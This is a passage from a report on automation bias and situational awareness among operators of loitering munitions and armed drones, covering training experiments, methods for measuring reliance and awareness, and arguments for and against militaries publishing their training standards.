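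Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then changed the kind of failure. In this experiment, the aid stayed silent during two of the ten training faults for one group, while the other group only heard a warning that it might fail. The results for the 23 students in the analysis were:

| What the aid did in the test | Error | Warned only | Also experienced silent failures |
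|---|---|---|---|
| First silent failure | Missed the fault | 80% | 18% |
| Second silent failure | Missed the fault | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Followed it | About 74% | About 74% |

Students who had experienced silent failures made far fewer omission errors the first time the aid stayed silent, but no fewer commission errors. They had learned to distrust the aid's silence but still trusted its diagnoses. After the earlier training with wrong diagnoses, people checked the diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

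Operators of loitering munitions probably need to practise with both wrong labels and missed warnings. A course in which the software often mislabels lorries as launchers might teach them to examine each lorry themselves, but still leave them relying on the software to warn them about a bus.

By the second silent failure, the warned group did almost as well as the other group, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first failure. Training therefore mainly spared people one mistake. That would be a modest benefit in many jobs, but an operator's first mistake with a weapon could kill everyone on a bus. The researchers also gave trainees feedback after each session to make sure they noticed the failures, and operators in combat often do not get such feedback.

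A larger experiment tested whether the benefit lasts. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 students work with the aid until it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Half had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start. Of these students, 4.5% followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others. In the longer, two-hour sessions, the students who had seen the early error also looked at more of the data needed to check each diagnosis (97.4% against 92.0%). This difference persisted throughout, even as their trust in the aid slowly recovered.

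The evidence that the errors themselves stayed lower is much weaker, as the results for short and long sessions show.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 followed it | 0 of 22 followed it |
| 20 | 3 of 22 followed it | 2 of 22 followed it |

After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one person. The numbers are too small to prove that the benefit faded, but they don't show that one bad experience protects people through a long run of good advice. Two hours is also much shorter than the months that may pass between a soldier's training course and combat.

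People can check the right data and still follow a wrong diagnosis. Eleven students in this experiment followed the final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened all the data that contradicted it. When questioned, four of the five seemed to have taken in little of what they had looked at. In another experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that 11 of the 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had looked at everything they needed to reject it. An instructor who only confirms that a trainee opened the camera view could therefore miss the problem, and it would be better to ask the trainee a question such as "What is on the back of the lorry?"

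The participants were mostly engineering students, and the data always clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. Operators judging a blurred image of a lorry have a harder task, so these percentages should not be used to predict performance in combat. The more useful finding is that training on one kind of machine error may not carry over to another.

To train operators, instructors need to know how the software fails. Hawley and colleagues recommend teaching its expected reliability, the causes of its errors and the conditions that make them more likely. They cite research in which people managed an imperfect aid reasonably well if they knew about its faults in advance, although an aid that was right less than 75% of the time was worse than none. An army cannot teach these things if the manufacturer has not measured them or keeps them secret. Hawley and colleagues also doubt that even well-prepared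 operators can adjust their trust to each situation.

### Warnings, displays and deciding first

Telling people about automation bias takes far fewer resources than staging machine failures, but researchers disagree about whether it works. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. *Check the box!* cites a flight-simulator study in which people did better than a control group after learning about automation bias and being encouraged to check the system.

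The two claims can both be true if instruction reduces the bias without eliminating it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* also found, in a tissue-sorting experiment like Vicente and Matute's, that a warning made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. But everyone in the Berlin experiments had heard that the aid could fail, and most of those who had only heard it missed the first silent failure. A general warning is worth giving because it takes almost no effort, but it should not replace practice with specific errors.

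Changes to the display may help more. A presentation published by the National Academies summarises 15 studies of automation transparency, or showing people how the automation works. Twelve of them found that transparency reduced the harm when the automation failed, and none found that it increased the harm. The presentation also suggests explaining the automation, including how it could fail, before people use it, which a training course could do. Explanations on a targeting screen take effort to read, so marking the part of the image that led to the label is probably better than showing a paragraph of text.

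Another approach is to make people record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. In Agudo and colleagues' experiment, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 150 people in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty, and recording their judgement first reduced their agreement with wrong advice.

A targeting program could work the same way. It would draw a box around the vehicle but hide the label until the operator had chosen "launcher", "lorry", "something else" or "cannot tell". If the operator and the software disagreed, the program could require another look or a second person's opinion. Unlike with training, operators would not have to remember a lesson from months ago, because the program would make them judge the vehicle before seeing the label every time.

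This procedure has its own weaknesses:

- The box already tells the operator that the software has found something, so their judgement is not fully independent.
- The extra step takes a few seconds, which might let a real launcher escape.
- Operators who expect the label to be "launcher" may start choosing it automatically, so the procedure turns into another drill.
- It does nothing about a bus that arrives after the operator has approved the strike.

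People can also change a correct answer once they see the machine's, as some of the West Point cadets did.

None of these experiments compared a judgement-first procedure with practice on machine errors in the same task, so it is unclear which prevents more mistakes. The two methods address somewhat different problems, and an army could use both. If it could use only one, the procedure might be the better choice for wrong labels, because its effect does not depend on memory. Operators would still need to learn to watch for things that the software cannot detect.

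### Courses for the Switchblade and the Phoenix Ghost

Public accounts usually describe loitering-munition training as much shorter than a Patriot crew's. When the United States supplied Switchblades to Ukraine in 2022, American officials said soldiers needed "some minimal training". Ukrainians also took a week-long American course on the Phoenix Ghost, another expendable attack drone.

A 40-hour week is less than 1% of Norman's 5,000 hours, but the comparison is a little unfair because an infantry munition is far simpler than a Patriot battery, and people who already fly drones do not start from the beginning. Ukraine was also fighting an invasion, so every extra week of training kept operators away from the front. A week may well be enough to learn to launch a munition, find a vehicle on video and hit it.

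It is much less clear that a week is long enough to learn when not to attack. A course's length does not show whether trainees practised aborting an attack, lost the video link during a dive or saw the tracker jump to the wrong vehicle. If the operator finds and marks every target, the course may not need to cover wrong machine labels. But a later software version could start suggesting targets, which would change the job for an operator who had trained for a week. The Patriot's PDB-6 upgrade shows how a software change can leave operators undertrained.

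US policy addresses this problem in general terms. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version requires training that enables operators and commanders to understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and the armed services must review that training periodically. They must also certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities and procedures, so that operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force.

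The directive does not set a minimum number of training hours or list machine errors that operators must practise handling. That flexibility is sensible because the policy covers weapons from small munitions to air-defence batteries, which could hardly share one course. But it also lets each service decide what "understand" means, so a service could certify an operator who can recite the software's limitations but has never had to reject one of its labels.

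## How operators are tested

Militaries usually certify operators on how many hours they have practised, whether they follow procedures and whether they hit their targets. An operator can do well on all of these without ever having seen the system give a wrong prompt.

### What certification records

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Approved Training Requirements for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2025) sets out how a Marine becomes an attack-drone operator. Candidates first spend 20 hours on an approved simulator, at least ten of them wearing video goggles. They then take a ten-day basic course and a 15-day attack course, and qualify by completing both under a certified instructor. Their units keep records of the simulator and flight hours. These are trial courses, and the U.S. Marine Corps' *Establishment of the Marine Corps Robotics Integration Group* assigns a new group to coordinate turning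 them into formal programmes.

The requirements include no score for judging targets, although the courses may test this. Marines fly many of these drones by hand, so they often have no machine label to reject. If later versions suggest targets, completing 220 hours of preparation will not show whether an operator can spot a wrong suggestion.

The Patriot's entry-level crew certificate had the same gap. Hawley and Mares reproduce one battalion's list of the seven tasks it required. These include moving the battery, reloading missiles and fighting hostile aircraft and ballistic missiles, but not rejecting a track that the software had misclassified. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army's board of inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

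The US Air Force publishes more detailed rules for crews of the MQ-9 Reaper, a reusable armed drone. These are some of the standards in the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Aircrew Evaluation Criteria* (2023):

| What the examiner grades | Standard |
|---|---|
| Missile release | Within 15 seconds and 1 km of the plan for full marks |
| Attacks | At least 50% valid |
| Finding targets | All assigned targets for a pass; below 60% is a fail |
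| Target analysis | Identifies the target's key features and what the activity means |
| Situational awareness | Recognises the need to act and handles unexpected events |

The 50% figure concerns whether the release, impact and effects met criteria in a separate tactics manual. It does not mean that crews may attack the wrong target half the time, and a pilot who fires without clearance fails that part of the evaluation. But the rules do not require examiners to present a wrong target label, so a crew whose targets were all genuine could pass without showing that it would have rejected a false one.

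The Air Force tests how crews supervise automatic landings. Examiners grade whether the crew monitored the landing properly and intervened correctly and in time. They could grade supervision of target recognition in much the same way.

### Measuring reliance

A test of reliance needs two rates, the share of wrong prompts that the operator accepts and the share of correct prompts that they reject. A single accuracy score combines these errors. If 95% of prompts are correct, an operator who approves everything scores 95% despite accepting every wrong prompt.

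Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed partly to study radar operators, turns the two rates into measures of skill and caution. It assumes that each prompt leaves the operator with an impression of how well the video supports the label, and that the operator approves when this impression is strong enough. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the operator tells correct prompts from wrong ones. The response threshold (c) measures how much support they want before approving. If *H* is the share of correct prompts accepted and *F* the share of wrong prompts accepted, then

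d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate to a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The operator leans towards approving if c is negative and towards rejecting if it is positive.

Suppose an operator judges 160 correct prompts and 40 wrong ones. The first row below gives the result, and the other two show how different kinds of training might change it.

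| | Correct prompts accepted | Wrong prompts accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 152 (95%) | 12 (30%) | 2.17 | −0.56 |
| After a stern warning | 112 (70%) | 2 (5%) | 2.17 | +0.56 |
| After practice with look-alike vehicles | 152 (95%) | 2 (5%) | 3.29 | 0 |

After the warning, the operator is no better at telling lorries from launchers and now rejects 30% of correct prompts. An examiner who counted only wrong prompts would miss this and think the warning had worked as well as the practice.

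The right threshold depends on the software and on what the errors would cost. If a share *a* of prompts is correct, and accepting a wrong prompt is *k* times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the best threshold is

c* = ln[k(1 − a)/a] / d′

With software that is right 90% of the time and *k* = 10, c* is about 0.05, so this operator's −0.56 is too lenient. If both errors were equally bad (*k* = 1), c* would be about −1.0 and the same operator would be too strict. Psychologists can't set *k*, because it is a legal and moral judgement.

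Testers can check for calibrated reliance without agreeing on *k*. They could run one session with software that is right 95% of the time and another with software that is right 70% of the time, and tell the operator both figures. An ideal operator with a d′ of 2.17 would raise their threshold, c, by about 0.97 between the sessions, whatever *k* is. An operator whose threshold barely moves is not using the accuracy figures they were given.

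The formulas for these measures assume that operators' impressions of correct and wrong prompts vary by the same amount. They also give no finite answer when a rate is 0 or 100%, so analysts usually add a small correction to the counts. Small tests are imprecise. If an operator accepts 12 of 40 wrong prompts, the result is compatible with a true acceptance rate of about 18% to 45%.

### Measuring awareness

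An operator could have a perfect d′ for labels and still fail to notice a bus during the dive. Researchers most often measure situational awareness by asking operators questions about the situation or having them rate their own awareness.

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed, the tester freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screen and asks questions with definite answers. For the strike on the road, these might be:

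- Perception: how many people are within 50 metres of the lorry?
- Understanding: which of them are waiting for the bus?
- Projection: which will reach the lorry first, the bus or the munition?

According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, SAGAT detects differences better when the tester asks the questions at random times rather than at the end.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the tester questions the operator while the simulation keeps running and the screen stays visible. The tester signals that a question is waiting, the operator accepts it when ready, and the tester times the reply. Someone who is following events either knows the answer or knows where to look, so a fast, correct reply suggests good awareness. A long delay before accepting the question suggests that the operator is busy.

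Self-ratings are the cheapest option. After the task, operators rate how well they understood what was happening, often with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART).

*Measuring Situation Awareness*, which combines 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies, finds the strongest evidence for SAGAT. It was more sensitive than real-time questions, such as SPAM's, and predicted performance better. But the supporting evidence comes from Endsley's own reviews, and a critic has warned that selecting results by statistical significance can exaggerate how well a measure predicts performance. SAGAT seems the best choice at present, though independent researchers should test it more.

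Self-ratings did much worse. Most studies found no significant correlation between SART and the question-based measures, and Endsley argues that self-ratings mainly reflect confidence and workload. People may also rate their awareness more highly after a success. An operator who is sure the road is empty because the bus is outside the picture would give themselves a high rating. Testers could still compare self-ratings with SAGAT scores to help identify overconfident operators.

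A good awareness score is only partial evidence that an operator will act correctly. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. An operator may know that a bus is coming and still abort the strike too late, or may hold fire by luck without having seen the bus.

The questions can also disturb the task. A SAGAT freeze interrupts it, and a question about the bus may make the operator look for buses after the restart. SPAM gives a busy operator an extra job, and a question in the last five seconds of a dive could cause a missed abort. Testers can reduce the problem by asking questions in some runs and measuring abort decisions in others. Neither SAGAT nor SPAM is suitable during a real attack.

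It is less clear how well these methods work for a whole command post. In *Situation awareness measurement*, Salmon and colleagues reviewed the existing methods for use in military command systems and concluded that no valid and reliable technique had yet emerged for such systems. They cited the loss of the Tornado as one reason to want such a technique.

### A test with wrong prompts

The most direct way to find out whether operators catch the machine's errors is to put wrong prompts among correct ones without warning. For a loitering munition, testers could do it like this:

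1. Collect video in which they know what every vehicle was, including cases that the current software got wrong.
2. Show the labels as the weapon would show them. Most should be correct, with the wrong ones at random points.
3. Add runs in which the software misses a launcher, or in which a bus arrives after approval and no alert sounds.
4. Record each decision, how long it took and which views the operator opened.
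5. Show the same vehicles, without labels, to similar operators.
6. Afterwards, ask the operator what they saw in each case that they got wrong.

If operators without labels mistake 10% of the lorries for launchers, and operators with wrong labels mistake 30%, the wrong labels raise the error rate by about 20 percentage points.

The questions at the end help separate automation bias from poor situational awareness. An operator who noticed the drainage pipes but approved anyway probably relied too much on the label. One who can't describe the lorry's load never took it in.

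Operators can be told that a test may contain wrong prompts, since they should know that the real software makes mistakes, but they should not know how many there are or when they will appear. Their response to the first error is particularly informative. In the Berlin experiments, most students who had only heard a warning missed the first silent failure but caught the second. Averaging over many errors would hide how badly they did before they became suspicious.

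### How many wrong prompts are enough

Suppose an operator rejects every wrong prompt in a test. This doesn't prove that they always would. If their true chance of accepting a wrong prompt is *p*, the chance of a perfect score on *n* independent wrong prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

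| Wrong prompts, all rejected | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Chance of a perfect score for someone who accepts 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 21% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Almost none |

To show that they accept fewer than 1% of wrong prompts, an operator must reject about 300 wrong prompts without a mistake. If the test allows one mistake, it needs about 475. A test with ten wrong prompts can identify an operator who approves everything, but most operators who accept one wrong prompt in 20 would complete it without a mistake.

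If a test requires an operator to judge 300 wrong prompts and the software is wrong 2% of the time, the operator would have to judge 15,000 prompts in total, which would take 125 hours at 30 seconds each. If testers made a quarter of the prompts wrong, the test would take ten hours.

However, operators who meet an error every few minutes become unusually alert. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. An operator who accepts 1% of wrong prompts in the ten-hour test might therefore accept many more in combat, where errors are rarer. Frequent errors probably raise c without raising d′.

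Pooling results across operators avoids some of this. If thirty operators each judge 500 prompts, ten of them wrong, the test provides 300 trials with wrong prompts at the realistic 2% error rate, and each operator needs only about four hours. If nobody makes a mistake in those trials, the group's average failure rate is probably below 1%.

The test provides evidence about the group and the system, not about each operator. An operator who accepts 20% of wrong prompts has an 11% chance of rejecting ten in a row, and would raise the average error rate of a group of 30 on such prompts by less than one percentage point. The trials must also be reasonably independent. If all 30 operators see the same ten lorries, the test covers only ten of the software's possible errors.

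Another solution is to spread the trials over ordinary training. Airport security already does something similar, using software that adds images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags and tells screeners after they respond that the image was fake. An army could insert one wrong prompt a week into each operator's simulator sessions. Thirty operators would produce 300 trials in ten weeks, but one operator would need almost six years, and the early results would be out of date by then.

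### Testing the person and the crew

A crew, like a group reviewing a target list, can catch mistakes that one member misses, but only if its members judge independently. Testers cannot determine this from individual scores, so they have to test the crew together.

A good crew score can also hide a weak operator whose mistakes a colleague keeps correcting. The Air Force partly addresses this by grading MQ-9 pilots on getting clearance and releasing the weapon properly, and sensor operators on tracking the target and interpreting the picture.

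Crew results also go out of date when people leave. A sample record in the Patriot guide by Hawley and Mares shows three soldiers who joined a unit at different times and passed the entry-level crew certificate on the same day. If one later transferred, the other two would still have passed, but nobody would have tested them with the replacement.

Tests could also check whether the crew still rejects a wrong label under pressure from a superior. In some runs, an instructor playing the commander could insist that the lorry is a launcher.

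### When to test again

A software update can make an old test result irrelevant. Suppose an operator correctly rejects 300 lorries that one version mislabels as launchers. If the next version recognises lorries but mistakes cranes for launchers, those trials are weak evidence of how the operator will perform with it. Stensrud and colleagues recommend that developers reassess, for each new iteration of a drone system, which tasks it performs and how complex its surroundings are. Testers could then use the new version's errors as the incorrect prompts in the next test.

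Fully retesting every operator after every update would be impractical, especially if the software changes every few weeks. An update probably requires a new test if it changes what the software labels, how it shows a target or what the munition does after losing its link, but a correction to the battery display hardly needs one. Before deciding whether to requalify each operator, the army could run a pooled test with the new errors to see whether the update has caused a general problem.

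When the Air Force gave the MQ-9 automatic take-off and landing, it certified crews on the new function separately until it could become part of the regular evaluation. The initial certification did not require a formal evaluation, and any instructor certified in the function could sign it off. Examiners must use a simulator that matches the unit's software and ground-station version, so that crews don't pass the evaluation on a system they no longer use.

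Skills also fade when the software stays the same. US joint standards for drone crews require exams, flight or simulator checks, and then regular training and assessment, according to Scheff, Sadler and colleagues (2025), in *Personnel Selection, Roles, and Training for sUAS*. The best time to measure how much operators have forgotten is before a refresher course, because a test on its last day measures their skill after practice, which may be much better than it was the week before.

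### From the simulator to combat

In a simulator, testers know what every vehicle is and can present the same mistake to many operators. But the video may be clearer than in combat, and the operator knows that nobody will die. The Air Force tells examiners to evaluate MQ-9 crews in live flight as much as possible, and requires live flight for initial evaluations and inexperienced pilots. It also allows evaluations during combat deployments, but asks commanders to weigh the need for an evaluation against how objective it will be.

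Combat is a poor place to measure whether operators catch errors. Testers can't responsibly insert a wrong label into a real attack, and often nobody establishes what was in a targeted vehicle. Reviewers can study the recordings, but hindsight may make the target look easier to identify than it was.

A useful middle step is to fly an unarmed munition over a range where some lorries carry launch tubes and others carry pipes. The testers know which is which, so they can make some of the labels wrong, and the operator has to cope with real wind, delay and poor video. If operators accept 5% of wrong labels in the simulator but 15% on the range, the simulator is too easy, and the army should not use the simulator result to decide how many munitions to give each operator.

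## Whether militaries should publish their training standards

In their 2023 study of loitering munitions, Bode and Watts recommend that states publish details of operators' training "to the greatest extent possible". They mainly want to help ensure that armies do not inadvertently set operators up to fail, and that operators can overcome automation bias and poor situational awareness. They also expect publication to spread training practices, even between adversaries, and to let the public scrutinise those practices.

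Publishing a course helps the operators who take it only if someone reads it, notices a gap and persuades the army to close it. The recommendation is also weaker than the quoted phrase suggests, because it first asks states to share training details "where appropriate", which lets each state decide what is appropriate. Bode and Watts do not propose a format or say which details matter most.

### Four things an army could publish

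"Training standards" can refer to several kinds of information, and the risks of publishing them differ a great deal.

| What the army publishes | Invented example | What outsiders learn | What an enemy could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllabus | Ten simulator sessions on look-alike vehicles | Which skills the army teaches | Probably little |
| Pass standard | Reject at least 38 of 40 wrong labels and accept at least 144 of 160 correct ones | What the army considers good enough | Little, unless it describes the labels |
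| Test results | Operators rejected 36 of 40 wrong labels by day, but 28 at dusk | How well operators do in the test | When operators are easiest to fool |
| Tactics | Where to loiter and from which direction to dive | Very little about the quality of training | How to hide from the munition or shoot it down |

None of Bode and Watts's three aims requires an army to publish its tactics. Another army could copy a good syllabus, but outsiders could not tell from it whether anyone had learned the material. They would need the test results, the pass standard and a description of the test.

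### Arguments for publication

The simplest argument for publication is that outsiders may notice weaknesses that an army has missed or chosen to tolerate. After the Patriot shootdowns, for example, Hawley's team compared American and Israeli courses. Outsiders could similarly spot a loitering-munition course in which the software is always right by comparing it with one that includes wrong labels.

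However, one course may be shorter than another because it prepares people for an easier job, so a difference between them is not necessarily a defect. Comparing courses therefore helps people raise questions more than it helps answer them, but the questions can still be useful if the army has no good answer.

Publication might also help allies work together, though this is an inference from how coalitions operate. When the Tornado was lost, an American Patriot crew killed British airmen, so Britain had a direct interest in how the US Army trained its crews. A coalition commander could use published standards to decide whether another country's operators should attack targets near friendly troops.

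However, allies can exchange this information privately, including results and tactics that they would never make public. Their needs are therefore a good reason to share standards but a fairly weak one to publish them. The main exception is a country that joins a coalition at short notice without an agreement for exchanging such information.

Bode and Watts also want states to release more technical detail about human control, and regard this as integral to "verification, certification, and trust building efforts". Publishing training standards could contribute. If a government said that its operators carefully verify every target, but its published course had them approve 200 genuine launchers and never reject anything, the claim would look doubtful.

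Publishing training standards can discredit a military's claim of human control more easily than it can confirm one. Even if the training were good, outsiders still would not know which mode the weapon was in, how much time the operator had, or what the commander had ordered.

The last argument for publishing is that rivals would be less likely to misread an accident. Confidence-building measures are steps, such as sharing information, that states take to lower the risk of misreading one another. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that such measures could reduce the risk of military AI causing accidents or unintended conflict. In September 2026, the British delegate told a UN expert group that a voluntary exchange of practice could build international confidence in the standards of states' legal reviews of new weapons, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations'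 *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Applying the same reasoning to operators' training is an inference.

Publication may not have this effect, and good results could even make an accident look more suspicious. Suppose a munition hits a rival's border post. Before the strike, the rival thought there was a one in 1,000 chance of a deliberate attack that month and a four in 1,000 chance of an accidental one. It would now see a 20% chance that the strike was deliberate. If excellent published test results had already convinced the rival that the chance of an accident was only one in 1,000, it would see a 50% chance.

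After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, many Iranians believed the attack was deliberate, partly because it seemed impossible that such an advanced ship could mistake an airliner for a fighter. To make a genuine accident believable, a state would have to disclose how often its operators fail, and probably also release the recording of the incident.

### Arguments against publication

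The most serious objection is that publishing the standards could show opponents how to deceive operators. Militaries already treat some of this information as sensitive, such as the software's error rate in the sonar experiment.

An enemy who learned that operators often accept wrong labels at dusk could put out decoys then and make the army waste munitions on them. If the enemy learned that operators always abort when a bus comes within 50 metres, it might park buses next to its launchers, which would endanger the civilians the abort rule is meant to protect.

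Both examples depend on detailed results or tactics. An enemy would learn little from a syllabus that includes "civilians arriving during the dive", since the laws of war already require armies to consider civilians. Overall results are a harder case. If an army announced that its operators accept 30% of the software's wrong labels, an enemy could roughly estimate how often a decoy that fools the software would also fool the operator. Delaying publication would help only if the army used the time to correct the weakness.

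Another objection is that outsiders cannot tell from a published standard whether an army follows it. An army can publish an excellent course but teach it badly or not at all. The Patriot unit that tested new software in about 2006 completed its training events without meeting its performance objectives. A similar gap exists between the law on weapon reviews and what states do. Ukraine told the UN expert group that some states bound by the treaty duty to review new weapons have no procedure for doing so, while some states outside the treaty have effective ones.

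A published standard can still be useful because people can check an army's practice against it. After a wrong strike, an investigator could ask whether the operator had passed the test the army said was compulsory, and former operators could say publicly that no such test existed. But this works best in countries with independent inquiries and a free press. A government that faces neither could publish a fictional standard at little risk, so a public ranking of armies might reward dishonest ones.

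Training hours and pass marks are the easiest figures to publish, but they are among the hardest to compare. A course for attack drones that people fly by hand needs many hours just to teach flying, whereas an operator whose munition flies itself can spend those hours learning to judge targets. A 90% pass mark is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the test was. These problems are a good reason not to publish the figures alone, but an army could also describe the task and the test conditions, so they don't justify publishing nothing.

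In wartime, training courses can change faster than militaries can publish them. If the software changes every few weeks, instructors might stop using a document before officials approve its release. An army that is losing operators also has better uses for its experienced instructors than writing public documents. However, the pass standard could stay the same for longer. For example, an army could keep requiring operators to reject 95% of wrong labels while it updated the labels in the test. The objection to publishing is also much weaker in peacetime.

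States may also train to the published measure, which would make it less reliable, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Suppose states publish only the share of wrong labels that their operators reject. An army could score 100% by teaching operators to reject every label. Also publishing the share of correct labels that operators reject would expose this, but an army could still rehearse the actual test clips, so the clips would have to be secret and change often.

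The objections about verification, comparability, changing courses and training to the test are inferences from how training and measurement work, not positions that states have taken on Bode and Watts's proposal.

Finally, publication might make weapons that some people want to ban seem more acceptable. A government could point to its training standard as evidence that a weapon needs no further rules. Bode and Watts do not raise this objection to their own proposal, but some of their arguments support it. They argue that the spread of loitering munitions has helped to normalise automation in targeting under uncertain human control. They also reject the view, which they attribute to some states, that existing use of such weapons is a guide to "good practices".

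They ask for both openness and binding law. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, takes a similar approach to training in its *Statement on Box V* (2026). It welcomed draft UN provisions on training and usable interfaces because they help people understand a weapon, but wanted states to turn the text into binding rules. The objection therefore applies mainly where a government offers a training standard instead of legal limits. Armies are already using loitering munitions, so keeping the training secret until a treaty exists would deny current operators, and the people near their targets, any benefit that scrutiny might bring.

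### What existing disclosures let people compare

The United States already publishes a good deal about its training, including the Marine Corps' simulator hours and course lengths for attack-drone operators and the Air Force's grading standards for MQ-9 crews. The Air Force keeps tactics in a separate manual with restricted distribution, which shows that a military can publish the standard operators must meet without revealing their tactics.

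These documents also show how publishing standards lets outsiders scrutinize them. Anyone who reads the MQ-9 standards can see that examiners do not have to show crews a wrong target label. It is hard to see how an enemy could benefit from knowing this, since the rule does not reveal which wrong labels would fool a crew. But the documents allow little comparison between countries, because few other armed forces publish anything so detailed and none of the documents reports results from a test of automation bias.

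The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is public and requires operators to be trained. Anyone can compare its 2012 and 2023 versions, or compare it with another government's policy. But it does not set a standard operators must meet to pass their training, so readers cannot use it to tell whether one armed service trains its operators better than another.

NATO's minimum training requirements for drone operators and pilots are closer to what is needed for a comparison. They list the knowledge and skills crews should have for each type of drone, and give allies common terms for describing qualifications. But they mostly cover operating the aircraft safely, which is a different skill from rejecting a wrong target. They also set a minimum that members can adopt, without requiring countries to publish how their crews perform. Two countries could both meet the requirements and still differ greatly in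 how well their operators judge targets.

Civil pilot licensing goes much further. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards for licences, and states must notify it when their own rules differ. ICAO also audits how well states oversee aviation and publishes the scores, including those for licensing and training. National regulators publish detailed pass standards. In the United States, for example, a candidate for a private pilot licence must stay within 100 feet of the chosen altitude during a steep turn.

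Even in aviation, hours are a poor basis for comparison. An American airline's co-pilot generally needs about 1,500 flight hours, while a multi-crew licence, which many other countries issue, requires at least 240 hours of training, much of it in simulators. Both pilots can do the same job in the same type of aircraft, and the difference in hours does not show which of them is safer.

Civil aviation can publish its training standards more easily than armies can, because knowing how an airline pilot makes a steep turn gives nobody a military advantage. Countries also need to trust one another's pilot licences, since aircraft cross borders every day. Publication of military standards would probably have to begin among allies, who have some of the same need to trust one another's training.

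States also exchange some information about how they review weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Some governments, including Britain's, have published their procedures, but they generally keep the individual reviews confidential. Outsiders can compare who conducts the reviews and which questions the reviewers ask, but they cannot tell whether two countries would reach the same decision about the same munition. The equivalent for training would be to publish the syllabus but withhold the test results.

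The Vienna Document, an agreement last updated in 2011, is the best precedent for disclosure between rivals. Under it, the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe exchange information each year about their forces and major equipment. They also describe their training programmes in general terms, announce large exercises in advance and accept a limited number of inspections. States can compare the size and equipment of one another's forces fairly well, but a general description of a training programme does not show how competent its graduates are.

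Information exchanged under the Vienna Document goes to governments, not the public, so a similar exchange of training standards would serve Bode and Watts's aim of spreading practices between adversaries but not their aim of public scrutiny. The Vienna Document also depends on states continuing to cooperate when relations are worst. In February 2022, Ukraine used its procedure to ask Russia to explain the troops near the border, and Russia did not answer. A state that intends to attack has little reason to answer its target honestly, and an exchange of training standards would have the same limitation.

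### What states have accepted so far

States have been much more willing to agree that operators need training than to publish what that training consists of. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. By the end of 2024, more than 50 states had endorsed it, agreeing that people who use or approve the use of military AI should be trained well enough to understand its capabilities and limitations and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

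The declaration comes closer than most agreements to calling for publication. Its endorsers agree to make their commitment public and to release appropriate information about how they implement it. But the declaration is not legally binding and does not define "appropriate", so a state could publish a short policy statement and claim, with some justification, to have kept its promise.

A separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), has produced three main documents:

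- The Hague, 2023: Bode and Watts report that 57 states agreed on a Call to Action. It encourages an exchange of lessons about reducing risks.
- Seoul, 2024: about 60 states supported a Blueprint for Action, under which relevant personnel should be able to understand and explain what military AI produces. It mentions training programmes among the measures that states should discuss.
- A Coruña, 2026: only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a further set of principles, which included training for personnel and sharing information on national oversight where security permits. The United States and China did not endorse them.

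None of these documents requires a state to publish a syllabus, a pass standard or test results. Bode and Watts cite an assessment that the early political declarations were unspecific about concrete measures, and the later REAIM documents remain unspecific about training measures.

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, has drafted more detailed wording. Its draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) provides that states should train operators and the responsible chain of command to understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, and should prevent and reduce automation bias as much as possible. "Should" makes both provisions weaker than a duty. In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots objected to the introduction to that part of the draft because it placed the measures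 outside states' legal obligations.

The draft encourages states to exchange information about legal reviews voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy, but it does not encourage them to do the same for training. Adding operators' training to that provision would be a small change to the text and would fit Britain's argument about building confidence, but states could still choose not to share anything.

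During the final session, Britain proposed that guidance and training should cover the whole chain of command and control, particularly weapon operators. On testing, Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted the text to refer to realistic simulations, while Britain said that simulations might not always be necessary. Given this disagreement, a common test of operators seems a long way off.

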